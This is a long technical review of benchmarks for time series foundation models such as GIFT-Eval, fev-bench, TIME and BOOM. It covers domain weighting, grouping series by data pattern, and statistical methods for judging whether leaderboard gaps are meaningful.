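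Aksu and colleagues also conclude that foundation models consistently do best on daily to yearly data. A foundation model does have the best mean rank at each of those frequencies, but not always the same one. Moirai-Large leads on daily data, Chronos on weekly data and TimesFM on monthly data. Eight of the 21 entries are foundation models, so the best of them is likely to do well even if the others don't. On monthly data, Moirai-Base has a mean rank of 19.20, worse than the seasonal naive forecast's 13.40.

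PatchTST's advantage at medium and long horizons is more robust. It remains when BizITObs is excluded, and frequency doesn't explain it. On the 25 short-horizon tasks with hourly or finer data, Moirai-Large leads PatchTST 5.64 to 6.16. On the 42 medium- and long-horizon tasks, all of which also use hourly or finer data, PatchTST leads 4.21 to 6.76. Most of these tasks use the same datasets at the same frequencies, so the horizon is the main difference. With 15-minute electricity data, for example, Moirai-Large ranks fourth and PatchTST seventh for 12-hour forecasts, but PatchTST ranks first for forecasts of 5 and 7.5 days.

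The cause is less clear. Aksu and colleagues blame the decline of TimesFM and Chronos on errors that build up as a model feeds its own forecasts back in. That explanation doesn't apply to Moirai-Large, because the original Moirai models don't reuse their forecasts in this way, according to Laglil and colleagues. Some foundation models also rank better at long horizons than at short ones. Moirai-Base improves from 8.84 to 5.43, and VisionTS from 14.65 to 9.57. PatchTST may benefit from being trained separately for each task, which let it specialise in each horizon.

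**Number of variates.** Aksu and colleagues report that deep learning models do best on multivariate data and foundation models on univariate data. PatchTST forecasts each variate separately, so its lead on multivariate data can't come from making better use of related variates. The table suggests that the lead comes from BizITObs. On the other 31 multivariate tasks, Moirai-Large leads by 4.58 to 5.61, a slightly larger margin than on univariate data.

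Aksu and colleagues similarly suggest that irregular data may be why foundation models do less well in transport and cloud computing. Cloud data has high lumpiness, meaning that its variance changes a lot from one stretch to the next. But they also find high lumpiness in nature and sales, where foundation models have the best mean ranks. In transport, the result depends on the measure, because TFT has the best mean rank but Moirai-Base has the lowest average CRPS.

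### Equal domain weights on fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues tested whether the mix of domains determines fev-bench's ranking. They gave each task the weight

w_r = 1 / (7 · n_g)

where n_g is the number of tasks in its domain, so that each of the seven domains has the same total weight. The nature domain has five tasks and energy has 26, so one nature task counts about five times as much as one energy task.

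| Model | Win rate, tasks equal | Win rate, domains equal | Skill score, tasks equal | Skill score, domains equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 47.3% | 45.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 84.1% | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 74.5% | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Toto | 72.5% | 71.8% | 40.8% | 39.9% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 68.8% | 41.5% | 39.7% |
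| Moirai-2.0 | 67.5% | 67.3% | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 67.5% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 48.7% | 32.2% | 28.8% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 33.0% | 23.0% | 20.6% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By win rate, only Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt change places, and they were half a percentage point apart. By skill score, Toto overtakes TabPFN-TS, and the statistical ensemble overtakes CatBoost. The top three stay the same on both measures, as they did when Shchur and colleagues gave each frequency group equal weight. This is good evidence that Chronos-2 doesn't lead only because fev-bench has so many energy, retail and cloud tasks.

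Equal domain weights also lower the skill scores of the two foundation models that use covariates (by 2.0 points for Chronos-2 and 1.8 for TabPFN-TS) more than those of the other foundation models (by 0.7 to 0.9). This is probably because covariate tasks count for less. Energy and retail contain 34 of the 46 covariate tasks, and equal weighting cuts the two domains' combined weight from 46% to 29%.

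Equal domain weights don't correct an imbalance within a domain. Datadog's monitoring data still makes up three quarters of the cloud computing score. The three tasks from the Jena weather station rise from 3% to 8.6% of the overall score because the nature domain has few other tasks.

### When new weights change the order

Whether new weights can reverse two models depends on their gap in each domain:

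overall gap = Σ w_g · d_g, summed over domains g

where d_g is the difference between the two models' scores in domain g. New weights can reverse the order only if each model is ahead in some domain, and the weights needed may be extreme.

The order of PatchTST and Moirai-Large is easy to reverse because the two models are close overall but far apart within domains. PatchTST leads by 0.27 places overall, while the gaps within domains range from 4.40 places in its favour to 3.50 in Moirai-Large's. Converted to win rates, PatchTST's overall lead is 1.3 percentage points. Weighting domains equally lowers PatchTST's win rate by 0.9 points and raises Moirai-Large's by 0.7, which is just enough to reverse their order.

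The shifts on fev-bench are of a similar size or larger, up to 2.7 points for TFT. First place doesn't change because Chronos-2 leads TiRex by 8.1 points. The weights still matter in the middle of the table, where TFT's lead over the statistical ensemble shrinks from 5.9 points to 1.1.

Equal domain weights also have a drawback, because they make the result depend more on the few tasks in small domains. If all tasks are independent and equally noisy, the standard formula 1 / Σ w_r² gives the number of equally weighted tasks that would provide the same precision. With equal domain weights, that number is about 59 for GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks and about 74 for fev-bench's 100. Shchur and colleagues kept equal task weights for their main results because existing benchmarks use them.

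### Choosing weights for a purpose

Equal task weights show how well a model would do on average on a task drawn at random from the suite. That is useful for comparing models on a fixed test, but the average depends on how many tasks the suite's builders choose to make from each dataset. Equal domain weights suit someone who thinks the next dataset is equally likely to come from any of the seven domains. Equal source weights would keep one collection from counting many times, although sources vary a lot in size and relevance.

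Someone with a particular application can weight the domains to match it. Suppose that in 2024 an energy company made 70% of its forecasts on energy data and 30% on weather and other natural data. With these weights, Moirai-Large has a better mean rank than PatchTST (5.0 versus 6.2). For a delivery company that forecasts sales and traffic in equal parts, PatchTST has the better mean rank (4.5 versus 6.0).

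A domain average is useful only to the extent that the benchmark's data resemble the user's, and results for individual tasks are often a better guide. A data centre operator who relied on GIFT-Eval's cloud computing average would have chosen PatchTST, although Moirai-Large did better on seven of the eight tasks with data centre workloads.

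## Grouping by data pattern or testing one domain in depth

A domain average in a general benchmark often comes from two or three sources, and sources with the same domain label can give opposite results. Some researchers respond by building larger benchmarks for a single domain. Others ignore domains and group series by measured properties, such as how strongly they follow a daily cycle.

### The argument for domain benchmarks

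Syed, Ahamed and Wasi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that each domain needs its own explicit benchmark because fields produce data in different ways. Clinical records have irregular gaps, which can carry information because nurses measure blood pressure more often when a patient gets worse. Financial series are noisy and wander unpredictably. Weather and energy data follow physical laws and have nested cycles, such as days within years.

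To test the argument, Syed and colleagues ran seven foundation models on 72 datasets from healthcare, finance, energy, nature, transport and retail. They ranked the models by mean absolute error within each domain, and no model ranked first in all six. With about 12 datasets per domain, some differences between the domain rankings would arise by chance even if one model were slightly better everywhere.

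Syed and colleagues ask for results for each domain, tests of models built for one domain, and a framework for measuring how well skill transfers between domains. One objection is that existing suites already publish domain tables. They reply that these suites are so unbalanced that weak results in small domains barely affect the overall score. Another objection is that models become general when users adapt them to each field, which would make zero-shot results by domain less important.

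Healthcare best supports their case. The healthcare data in GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME consists of regular counts, such as monthly patients or weekly infections, so none of these suites tests models on the irregular records that Syed and colleagues describe. ODonnell, Kolbeinsson and colleagues, in *Towards Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models on Native Scientific Data*, found that forcing irregular measurements onto a uniform time grid greatly reduces accuracy, by an amount that differs between model architectures. A benchmark that starts from gridded data can't measure this loss. The researchers propose a benchmark for nuclear fusion, healthcare and climate that keeps the original timestamps.

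Even on regular counts, models can rank differently on healthcare data than they do overall. Chronos-2 has the best mean rank on TIME, but it doesn't rank first on any of the three healthcare datasets. The table gives ranks by MASE from Qiao and colleagues.

| Dataset | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | TiRex | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patients in hospital, daily | 4 | 5 | 1 | TiRex |
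| COVID-19 patients in hospital, weekly | 5 | 4 | 2 | Sundial |
| Influenza, weekly | 8 | 1 | 10 | TimesFM-2.5 |

A different model wins on each of the three datasets, and two of the datasets come from the same COVID-19 records, so the results don't show which model a hospital should use. A larger healthcare benchmark could answer that question.

### BOOM and the monitoring of computer systems

Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, BOOM, in *This Time is Different*. It contains 2,807 series from Datadog's monitoring of its own systems. Sikder and Pillutla count 2,554, perhaps because they leave out nearly constant series, some of which Cohen and colleagues score separately. Each series is the result of one query, such as the number of failed requests to a service, split by type of error. The median series has 60 variates, compared with one in GIFT-Eval, and the time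 between observations ranges from ten seconds to a day. A language model labelled each series with one or more of five subfields (application usage, infrastructure, databases, networking and security), and people checked the labels.

Monitoring data has longer flat stretches, more sudden bursts and weaker cycles than the data in GIFT-Eval. TIME's screening would probably flag many of these series as nearly constant.

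Cohen and colleagues follow GIFT-Eval's rules for horizons and test windows but change how they average the results. Because errors on flat series can be zero, which would make the ordinary geometric mean zero, they use a shifted one:

shifted mean = exp( (1/R) · Σ log(x_r + s) ) − s

where x_r is the relative error on task r, R is the number of tasks and s is a small constant. With errors of 0 and 1 and a shift of 1, the result is 0.41 instead of 0. The shift has a cost, because the baseline's errors no longer cancel out and the choice of baseline can affect the order of the models.

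The table compares errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast on BOOM, its 32-series subset BOOMLET, and GIFT-Eval. Cohen and colleagues report the best size of each model for each benchmark, such as Moirai's base version on BOOM and its large version on GIFT-Eval.

| Model | BOOM, MASE | BOOMLET, MASE | GIFT-Eval, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto | **0.617** | **0.617** | **0.673** |
| Moirai | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.785 |
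| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.725 | 0.685 | 0.680 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.726 | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.964 |
| Auto-Theta | 1.123 | 1.030 | 0.978 |

Moirai ranks second on BOOM but behind TimesFM-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt on GIFT-Eval. It also ranks behind both on BOOMLET, a sample of 32 series from BOOM's Datadog data. This difference between the sample and the full collection supports testing one domain in depth, because fev-bench takes its Datadog tasks from BOOMLET.

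Toto, Datadog's own model, leads in all three columns. Its error is 15% lower than that of TimesFM-2.0 on BOOM but only 1% lower on GIFT-Eval. Datadog's internal monitoring data makes up 43% of Toto's training data. Cohen and colleagues took this data from production systems and the test data from a separate staging environment, so Toto had not seen the test series. But it had trained on a great deal of data from the same company's software, so BOOM can't show how large Toto's lead would be on another company's systems.

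The comparison also omits deep learning models trained separately for each dataset, because Cohen and colleagues consider them impractical for a company with millions of series. One of these is PatchTST, which led the cloud computing domain in the original GIFT-Eval comparison.

### Financial markets

In August 2026, the US Office of Financial Research published *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*. The benchmark covers shares, corporate bonds, US Treasuries, currencies, commodities, credit default swaps and options. It also includes indicators for banks and other intermediaries, and five datasets of basis spreads, the gaps between the prices of closely related assets.

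The benchmark's main contribution is consistent cleaning. Cleaning financial data takes many expert decisions. Dropping companies that went bankrupt, for example, removes the worst returns. When each study cleans its own data, nobody can tell whether a method won because it forecasts better or because its data was easier. The benchmark cleans each asset class according to a standard paper from academic finance and then tests every method on the same series.

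The comparison covers about a dozen univariate methods, including ARIMA, Theta and the deep learning model N-BEATS. None of them produced useful forecasts of asset returns, but machine learning and hybrid methods had an advantage on basis spreads and bank indicators.

A single "finance" score would hide this result. If a suite contains mostly returns, all models look about equally poor, and if it contains mostly bank indicators, machine learning looks useful. A domain benchmark has enough datasets to report the two separately. GIFT-Eval, whose economic and financial data all comes from M4, can't separate results by asset class.

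### Electricity, weather and exchange rates in 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, found another ranking that differs from those of the general suites. They tested 13 methods on Wikipedia page views, weather, air quality, the Danish electricity grid and exchange rates, and scored them only on observations from 2026. They say that all the models were published before then, but this is less certain for TimesFM-3, whose paper dates from 2026.

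The table gives mean ranks by MASE across the series in five of the seven groups, leaving out weekly and monthly page views.

| Method | Page views, daily | Weather | Air quality | Electricity | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 5.29 | **5.48** | 5.76 | 5.78 | 6.28 |
| TimesFM-3 | **4.58** | 5.88 | **5.68** | 5.70 | 7.14 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 4.64 | 6.17 | 5.89 | 6.89 | **5.93** |
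| Theta | 7.90 | 8.18 | 8.15 | **5.04** | 6.48 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.13 | 9.18 | 8.90 | 10.39 | 6.41 |

Theta, a classical method from 2000, ranks first on electricity. On exchange rates, the differences among all 13 methods could be due to chance, which agrees with the result for financial returns.

The electricity result is weak evidence against foundation models. The group has only 46 series from one country, and none of the foundation models is significantly worse than Theta. A domain benchmark needs many test windows as well as many series, but each series here has only one, the 48 hours starting on 1 January 2026. Half of the electricity test falls on New Year's Day, when demand is unusual.

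### How TIME turns a series into a code

A benchmark can also compare models on groups of series that behave alike, regardless of domain. Aksu and colleagues measured properties such as entropy and trend in GIFT-Eval, but used them only to explain the domain averages. Qiao and colleagues later used such properties to form the groups in TIME.

They begin by splitting each variate x into three parts that add up to it, with a standard method called STL:

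x = T + S + R

T is the trend, S the seasonal pattern and R the remainder. From these parts and the original variate, they compute seven features. Trend strength compares the variance of the remainder with that of trend and remainder together, and seasonal strength does the same for the seasonal pattern:

trend strength = max( 0, 1 − Var(R) / Var(T + R) )

seasonal strength = max( 0, 1 − Var(R) / Var(S + R) )

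Both range from 0 to 1. Six of the features are continuous, and each is set to 1 if the variate's value is above the median of all variates in TIME and to 0 otherwise. The seventh is stationarity, the tendency of a series to keep returning to a stable level. It is set to 1 if the augmented Dickey-Fuller test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the series can drift away for good.

The test week for one of TIME's Singapore car parks contains 672 readings. If the trend in those readings had a variance of 100, the daily pattern 900 and the remainder 100, and the three were uncorrelated, trend strength would be 1 − 100/200 = 0.50 and seasonal strength would be 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.90.

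Seasonal correlation measures whether the daily pattern keeps its shape from day to day. Seven days form 21 pairs. If the correlation is 0.95 for the 11 pairs within weekdays or within the weekend, and 0.60 for the 10 that pair a weekday with a weekend day, the average is 0.78. The medians in the table are invented to complete the example.

| Feature | What it measures | Car park | Median | Digit |
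|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend strength | Size of the trend relative to the remainder | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Trend linearity | Slope of a straight line through the trend | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Seasonal strength | Size of the cycle relative to the remainder | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Seasonal correlation | Similarity of the cycles to one another | 0.78 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Residual autocorrelation | Pattern left in the remainder | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1 |
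| Complexity | Spectral entropy, high for noise | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Stationarity | Result of the Dickey-Fuller test | p = 0.02 | – | 1 |

The car park's code is 0011101. To score a model on this pattern, the evaluator finds every variate with the same code, in any field, divides the model's error on each by the seasonal naive error, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios. Seven digits allow 128 codes, so each code covers an average of about 52 of TIME's 6,625 variates. Qiao and colleagues mostly report results for one digit at a time, which gives much larger groups.

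By the published formula, TIME measures linearity as the slope of the trend, including its sign, so a series that falls in a straight line, such as the number of free spaces in a car park that fills up steadily, gets a linearity digit of 0. "High linearity" in TIME's results therefore means a rising trend.

### What the pattern groups show

The models' ranking changes most clearly when the variates are grouped by stationarity. The table gives errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast, with each model's rank among the 12 in brackets. The column for all variates is an estimate that combines the two groups, weighted by size.

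| Model | Average over tasks | Average over variates | Stationary variates | Non-stationary variates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.662 (1) | 0.607 (1) | 0.605 (1) | 0.615 (2) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.669 (2) | 0.624 (2) | 0.626 (2) | 0.612 (1) |
| TiRex | 0.683 (3) | 0.649 (4) | 0.650 (4) | 0.646 (4) |
| Toto | 0.698 (4) | 0.660 (5) | 0.668 (6) | 0.624 (3) |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.703 (5) | 0.648 (3) | 0.648 (3) | 0.646 (4) |
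| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.718 (6) | 0.664 (6) | 0.662 (5) | 0.674 (6) |
| Sundial | 0.758 (9) | 0.676 (7) | 0.672 (7) | 0.699 (8) |

Chronos-2 leads on stationary variates and TimesFM-2.5 on non-stationary ones. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the models' designs suit different kinds of data. But TimesFM-2.5 leads by only 0.5%, the two models tie on CRPS, and just 16.6% of the variates are non-stationary. Toto's rise from sixth place to third is better evidence for their explanation, because its relative error falls by 7% from one group to the other.

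Apart from that one narrow loss, Chronos-2 has the lowest MASE in all 14 groups that the seven features define. Grouping by pattern therefore reveals little about which model is best on TIME, but it does show where the models differ more. On strongly seasonal variates, relative errors range from 0.565 for Chronos-2 to 0.846 for the original Moirai. On weakly seasonal ones, they range only from 0.654 to 0.732, so someone with weakly seasonal data can choose a model by speed or cost and lose little accuracy.

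### Most of the variates are server readings

Averaging over variates moves Moirai-2.0 from fifth place to third and Sundial from ninth to seventh. Qiao and colleagues report that the rankings depend on the level of averaging and leave open which level is right. The rankings probably change mainly because three datasets of processor use on Microsoft's Azure cloud contain 4,677 of TIME's 6,625 variates (71%) but make up only three of its 98 tasks. Energy has 12 tasks but only 28 variates.

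The pattern groups inherit this imbalance, although they were meant to cut across fields. TIME has 207 economic and financial variates in total and about 1,100 non-stationary variates, so at least four fifths of the non-stationary group must come from other fields. An economist who looks up the ranking for non-stationary data mainly sees how models perform in those other fields.

Azure also largely determines the medians. A variate with a seasonal strength of 0.60 counts as strongly seasonal if the median is 0.50 but weakly seasonal if it is 0.70, so adding a large dataset can change a variate's label even when its data stay the same. Thresholds fixed and published in advance would avoid this.

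The features are also uncertain for single variates. Qiao and colleagues compute them from the test stretch, or from the whole variate if that stretch has fewer than 500 steps. For two thirds of the variates, all from Azure, the test stretch is only three days long, which covers three daily cycles and less than one weekly cycle. Moreover, a user making a forecast can measure only the past, which may have a different code from the test period.

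Qiao and colleagues check that the two halves of each split differ, and report standardised differences between the group means of 1.54 to 2.98, where 0.8 counts as large. But any median split produces a large difference, and even random numbers from a normal distribution would give about 2.65. The check therefore shows only that the halves have different values of the feature, not that the feature affects forecasting.

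### What the features leave unexplained

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether two features of this kind explain where foundation models help. They measured the gain as the reduction in MASE from the best classical method to the best foundation model.

| Group | Gain | Seasonal strength | Spectral entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, weekly | 28.4% | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Page views, daily | 25.8% | 0.10 | 0.93 |
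| Page views, monthly | 16.9% | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6% | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Exchange rates, daily | Not significant | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Electricity, hourly | −10.6% | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Weekly page views and exchange rates have almost the same values on both features, but foundation models have their largest gain on one kind of data and no gain on the other. The comparison has only seven groups and two features. For weekly data, Moghadasi and Ghaderi also set the seasonal period to one step, so their measure couldn't detect a yearly cycle.

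They propose familiarity as a better explanation, because Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's training data and are also where the gains are largest. To separate the effect of familiarity from that of easy data, they compared foundation models with one another on the same series. TimesFM models rank 0.53 places better than Chronos models on page views and only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The effect is small and could have other causes, but Toto's much larger lead on Datadog's data fits the same explanation. A domain label at least hints at what a model has trained on, which a seven-digit code does not.

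### Changing a series to test one skill

Real series differ in many ways at once, so grouping them by pattern can't isolate the effect of one feature. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore proposes changing one feature of a real series and checking whether the forecast changes accordingly. The method, CaFE, covers eight features. Five concern a single series: trend, several simultaneous cycles, cycles of changing size, jumps between levels, and irregular events. The other three concern relations between series or between a series and its covariates.

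For the trend test, the software first checks that the history has a clear trend. It then multiplies the slope by a random factor λ between 1.25 and 3:

new value = x(u) + (λ − 1) · b · (u − u₀)

where x(u) is the original value at step u, b is the slope and u₀ is the last step of the history. Suppose a shop's sales rise by two units a day and λ is 1.5. The new slope is three units a day, and the actual value a week ahead rises by seven. The evaluator measures how closely the forecast follows:

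response error = √( Σ (Δŷ − Δy)² / Σ (Δy)² )

where Δy is the change in the actual values and Δŷ is the change in the forecast. A model that follows the change exactly scores 0, and one that ignores it scores 1. If the forecast rises by only half as much as the actual values at every step, the score is 0.5.

The table gives averages over the eight features for GIFT-Eval's short horizon.

| Model | MASE on changed series | Response error |
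|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | **1.29** | **0.626** |
| Toto-2.0 | **1.29** | 0.707 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.31 | 0.670 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.33 | 0.654 |
| Timer-3.5 | 1.39 | 0.795 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.40 | 0.710 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 1.41 | 0.853 |

Toto-2.0 ties for the lowest error but ranks fourth at following changes. On the trend test, a straight-line forecast follows the change better than any foundation model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that foundation models tend to pull their forecasts back towards the average.

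That tendency may not be a fault, because the stronger trend in the test continues by construction, while real trends often level off. Zhang and colleagues found that training Chronos-2 only to follow changes cut its response error by 21% but raised its MASE on the changed series by 12%. Training it both to follow changes and to forecast accurately improved both measures.

The results hardly depend on the random factors. Over ten repetitions with new random numbers, the standard deviation of a model's score was below 0.57% of its mean for MASE and below 2.15% for response error. The rankings from different repetitions had an average correlation of 0.987 on the short horizon and were identical on the medium and long ones. But every repetition changes series from the same benchmark, so these figures don't show how much the ranking would vary with other datasets.

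In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the profiles help someone choose a model. They left out one group of related datasets at a time, picked three models from the results on the rest, and checked whether the three included the best model for series with a given feature in the omitted data. Picking by ordinary overall MASE succeeded in 138 of 211 cases, by MASE on the changed series in 140, and by response error in 145. The seven extra successes from using response error instead of overall MASE are too few to establish an advantage, especially as the cases overlap.

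### Combining the two approaches

A benchmark for one field can't show whether a model will work in another. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) reports that zero-shot accuracy depends strongly on the domains in the training data. *Does Cross-Domain Pre-Training Truly Help Time-Series Foundation Models?* reports that training on many domains improves forecasts in some domains and severely harms them in others, often unexpectedly. BOOM's results alone couldn't have shown that Toto would also lead GIFT-Eval in May 2025. General suites are still needed to test whether a model works across fields, even if their domain averages are coarse.

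Grouping by data pattern is more useful within a domain than as a replacement for domains. *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (2026) separates traffic data into free flow, congestion and the transitions between them. For three foundation models on two standard datasets, the error reaches 11 miles per hour during transitions, compared with 3 overall. An average across transport data hides this difference, as would a single score on a large traffic benchmark. TIME's codes would not show it either, because they describe a whole variate and the transitions are short periods within it.

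A company's own data is its most relevant benchmark. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman recommends a rolling-origin test on that data over any public leaderboard. A shop that plans two weeks ahead could hold back its last 26 weeks of daily sales and compare a few models over 13 successive two-week forecasts. It could then score holiday weeks and promotions separately, since wrong forecasts cost it the most then.

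## How small a difference a benchmark can detect

The mean ranks on GIFT-Eval are exact for its 97 tasks, but people use the leaderboard to judge how models will do on other data. For that purpose, the benchmark's datasets are a sample, and an equally reasonable choice of datasets would have given somewhat different scores. The larger this sampling error, the further apart two models' scores must be before the benchmark provides good evidence that one is better.

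### Why 97 tasks count for fewer

GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks come from 28 datasets (Aksu et al.). Tasks from the same dataset tend to favour the same model, so the 97 tasks provide less evidence than 97 independent ones would.

A standard formula converts correlated tasks into an equivalent number of independent ones:

equivalent number = R² / Σ [ m_g · (1 + (m_g − 1) · ρ) ], summed over datasets g

R is the number of tasks, m_g is the number from dataset g, and ρ is the correlation between the gap separating the two models on one task and the gap on another task from the same dataset. Sikder and Pillutla estimated ρ for all 45 pairs of entries in GIFT-Eval's top ten and found values from 0 to 0.51, with a median of 0.14.

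| Correlation within a dataset | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| 0.14 (median pair) | 60 |
| 0.51 (highest pair) | 30 |
| 1 | 18 |

With perfect correlation, the number falls below 28 because the datasets have unequal weights. Adding series or test windows to a dataset makes its score more precise, but gives little information about how the models would do on a different dataset.

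### fev-bench's bootstrap

fev-bench publishes an uncertainty interval for every pair of models. Shchur and colleagues compute it with a bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing one:

1. The software arranges the errors in a table with one row for each of the 100 tasks and one column for each model.
2. It draws 100 rows at random and puts each one back before the next draw. Some tasks therefore appear two or three times, and about 37 don't appear at all.
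3. In the new table, it counts the share of tasks on which model A beats model B, and computes how much lower A's error is on average.
4. It repeats the last two steps 1,000 times and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because each draw picks a task and takes both models' errors on it. A hard task raises both errors, so its difficulty largely cancels out when the models are compared. Separate intervals for each model's overall score would lose this advantage, so Shchur and colleagues publish intervals only for pairs of models.

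Suppose A beats B on 60 of the 100 tasks. The interval for A's win rate runs from about 50% to 70%, so 60 wins are barely enough to rule out a tie. If the 100 tasks were really 50 tasks that each appeared twice, the correct interval would run from about 46% to 74%, and the result would be inconclusive.

A model beats every competitor with high confidence if the lower end of the interval for its win rate is above 50% against each of them. In the published comparison of 21 models, Chronos-2 is significantly ahead of all the others. The difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 is not significant. TiRex's win rate is 3.7 points higher and its average error is 0.7% lower, but Shchur and colleagues conclude that either model could come second with a different set of tasks.

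The bootstrap draws tasks one at a time, as if they were independent. fev-bench has fewer related tasks than GIFT-Eval, but its 100 tasks still come from only 39 families of data, by Sikder and Pillutla's count, so its intervals are probably too narrow. Wider intervals would leave TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 tied, and Chronos-2's lead of 8.1 points over TiRex would probably remain significant.

### From a standard error to a resolution

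An interval describes one pair of models. Sikder and Pillutla wanted a single figure for a whole leaderboard, so they defined its resolution as the smallest true difference that its datasets can reliably detect. Their tool, Vernier, computes this from the leaderboard's already published scores.

For each pair of entries, Vernier takes the difference d on every task. On GIFT-Eval this is a difference in rank. The average over all tasks is the gap that visitors see. Vernier then estimates the gap's standard error, the typical amount by which it would change with another sample of datasets. In its simplest form, the calculation is

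standard error = (1/R) · √( Σ_g ( Σ_r (d_r − gap) )² )

where the inner sum covers the tasks r from one source g. Adding the deviations within a source before squaring them accounts for the correlation. Suppose an entry does two places better than its average on all eight solar tasks. The sum is 16, and its square adds 256 to the total. If four of the deviations were +2 and four were −2, they would cancel and add nothing.

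This simple form underestimates the error when there are few sources, so Vernier uses a corrected version called CR2. It also replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which has wider tails. The resolution of a pair is then

resolution = ( t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀ ) · standard error

The first term is the threshold for a significant result at the 5% level. The second adds enough margin that a true difference of this size passes the threshold 80% of the time. The two terms add up to 2.80 with very many sources and about 3.0 on GIFT-Eval. A leaderboard's resolution is the median over the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten.

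### Fourth and fifth place on GIFT-Eval

On 7 September 2026, the entry in fourth place led Falcon-Agent, in fifth, by 0.91 rank places. The standard error of this gap was 2.24 places, more than twice the gap.

The threshold term for this pair is 2.11, so the observed gap would have to exceed 2.11 × 2.24 = 4.7 places to be significant. The 95% interval runs from −3.82 to 5.64, so Falcon-Agent could well be the better entry on a wider range of data. The p-value is 0.69, meaning that two equally good entries would show a gap at least this large about 69% of the time.

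The margin term is 0.86, so the resolution is (2.11 + 0.86) × 2.24, or about 6.7 places. If one entry were truly 6.7 places better, the observed gap would vary around that value from sample to sample and exceed 4.7 places in four samples out of five.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so halving it takes four times as many. To detect a true gap of 0.91 places, GIFT-Eval would need

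28 × ( 2.80 × 2.24 / 0.91 )² ≈ 1,340 datasets

or about 48 times as many as it has. Even this is probably too low. On the 25 fev-bench families that share no data with GIFT-Eval, differences between models vary more from source to source, and with data like that the requirement would rise by another factor of 1.6.

### False alarms

When two entries are equally good, a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference only 5% of the time. With few and unequal sources, the false positive rate can be higher without anyone noticing. Sikder and Pillutla therefore simulated 4,000 leaderboards with GIFT-Eval's layout and no true differences between entries. They also resampled the 28 real datasets 1,000 times for each of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

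The table compares the share of false alarms from the clustered test with that from a percentile bootstrap. The bootstrap resamples single tasks and whole datasets separately, and a difference counts only if both intervals exclude zero.

| Data without a true difference | Clustered test | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Correlation of 0.1 within datasets | 5.0% | 6.0% |
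| Correlation of 0.3 | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Correlation of 0.3, with extreme values | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Correlation of 0.5, with very lopsided datasets | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Real pairs, mean rank | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Real pairs, geometric mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Sikder and Pillutla decided in advance to replace the clustered test if its false-alarm rate on real mean-rank pairs fell outside 4% to 6%. The rate was 5.2%, so they kept the test. The bootstrap gives false alarms 6% to nearly 10% of the time when tasks are correlated. Resampling only single tasks, as fev-bench does, gives false alarms 10% to 35% of the time on GIFT-Eval's layout.

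### A different test for the geometric mean

Neither method works for the geometric mean of errors, where false alarms are about three times as frequent as they should be. For one pair, the clustered test's false-alarm rate reaches 37%. This happens because one dataset, often solar, can dominate a comparison that uses the geometric mean. When a sample leaves that dataset out, the estimated standard error is far too small and an accidental gap looks significant.

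Sikder and Pillutla tried four alternatives, and only the Wilcoxon signed-rank test passed. It works as follows:

1. Average the difference in log error between the two entries within each dataset.
2. Sort the 28 averages by size, ignoring their signs, and number them from 1 to 28.
3. Add up these numbers, counting those where the first entry lost as negative.
4. Compare the total with the totals from all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible combinations of signs.

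If the two entries are equally good, each is as likely as the other to do better on any dataset, so every combination of wins and losses is equally likely. The largest difference counts for only 28 of the 406 points, however extreme it is. False alarms occur in 5.6% of cases overall, and in at most 7.5% for any one pair.

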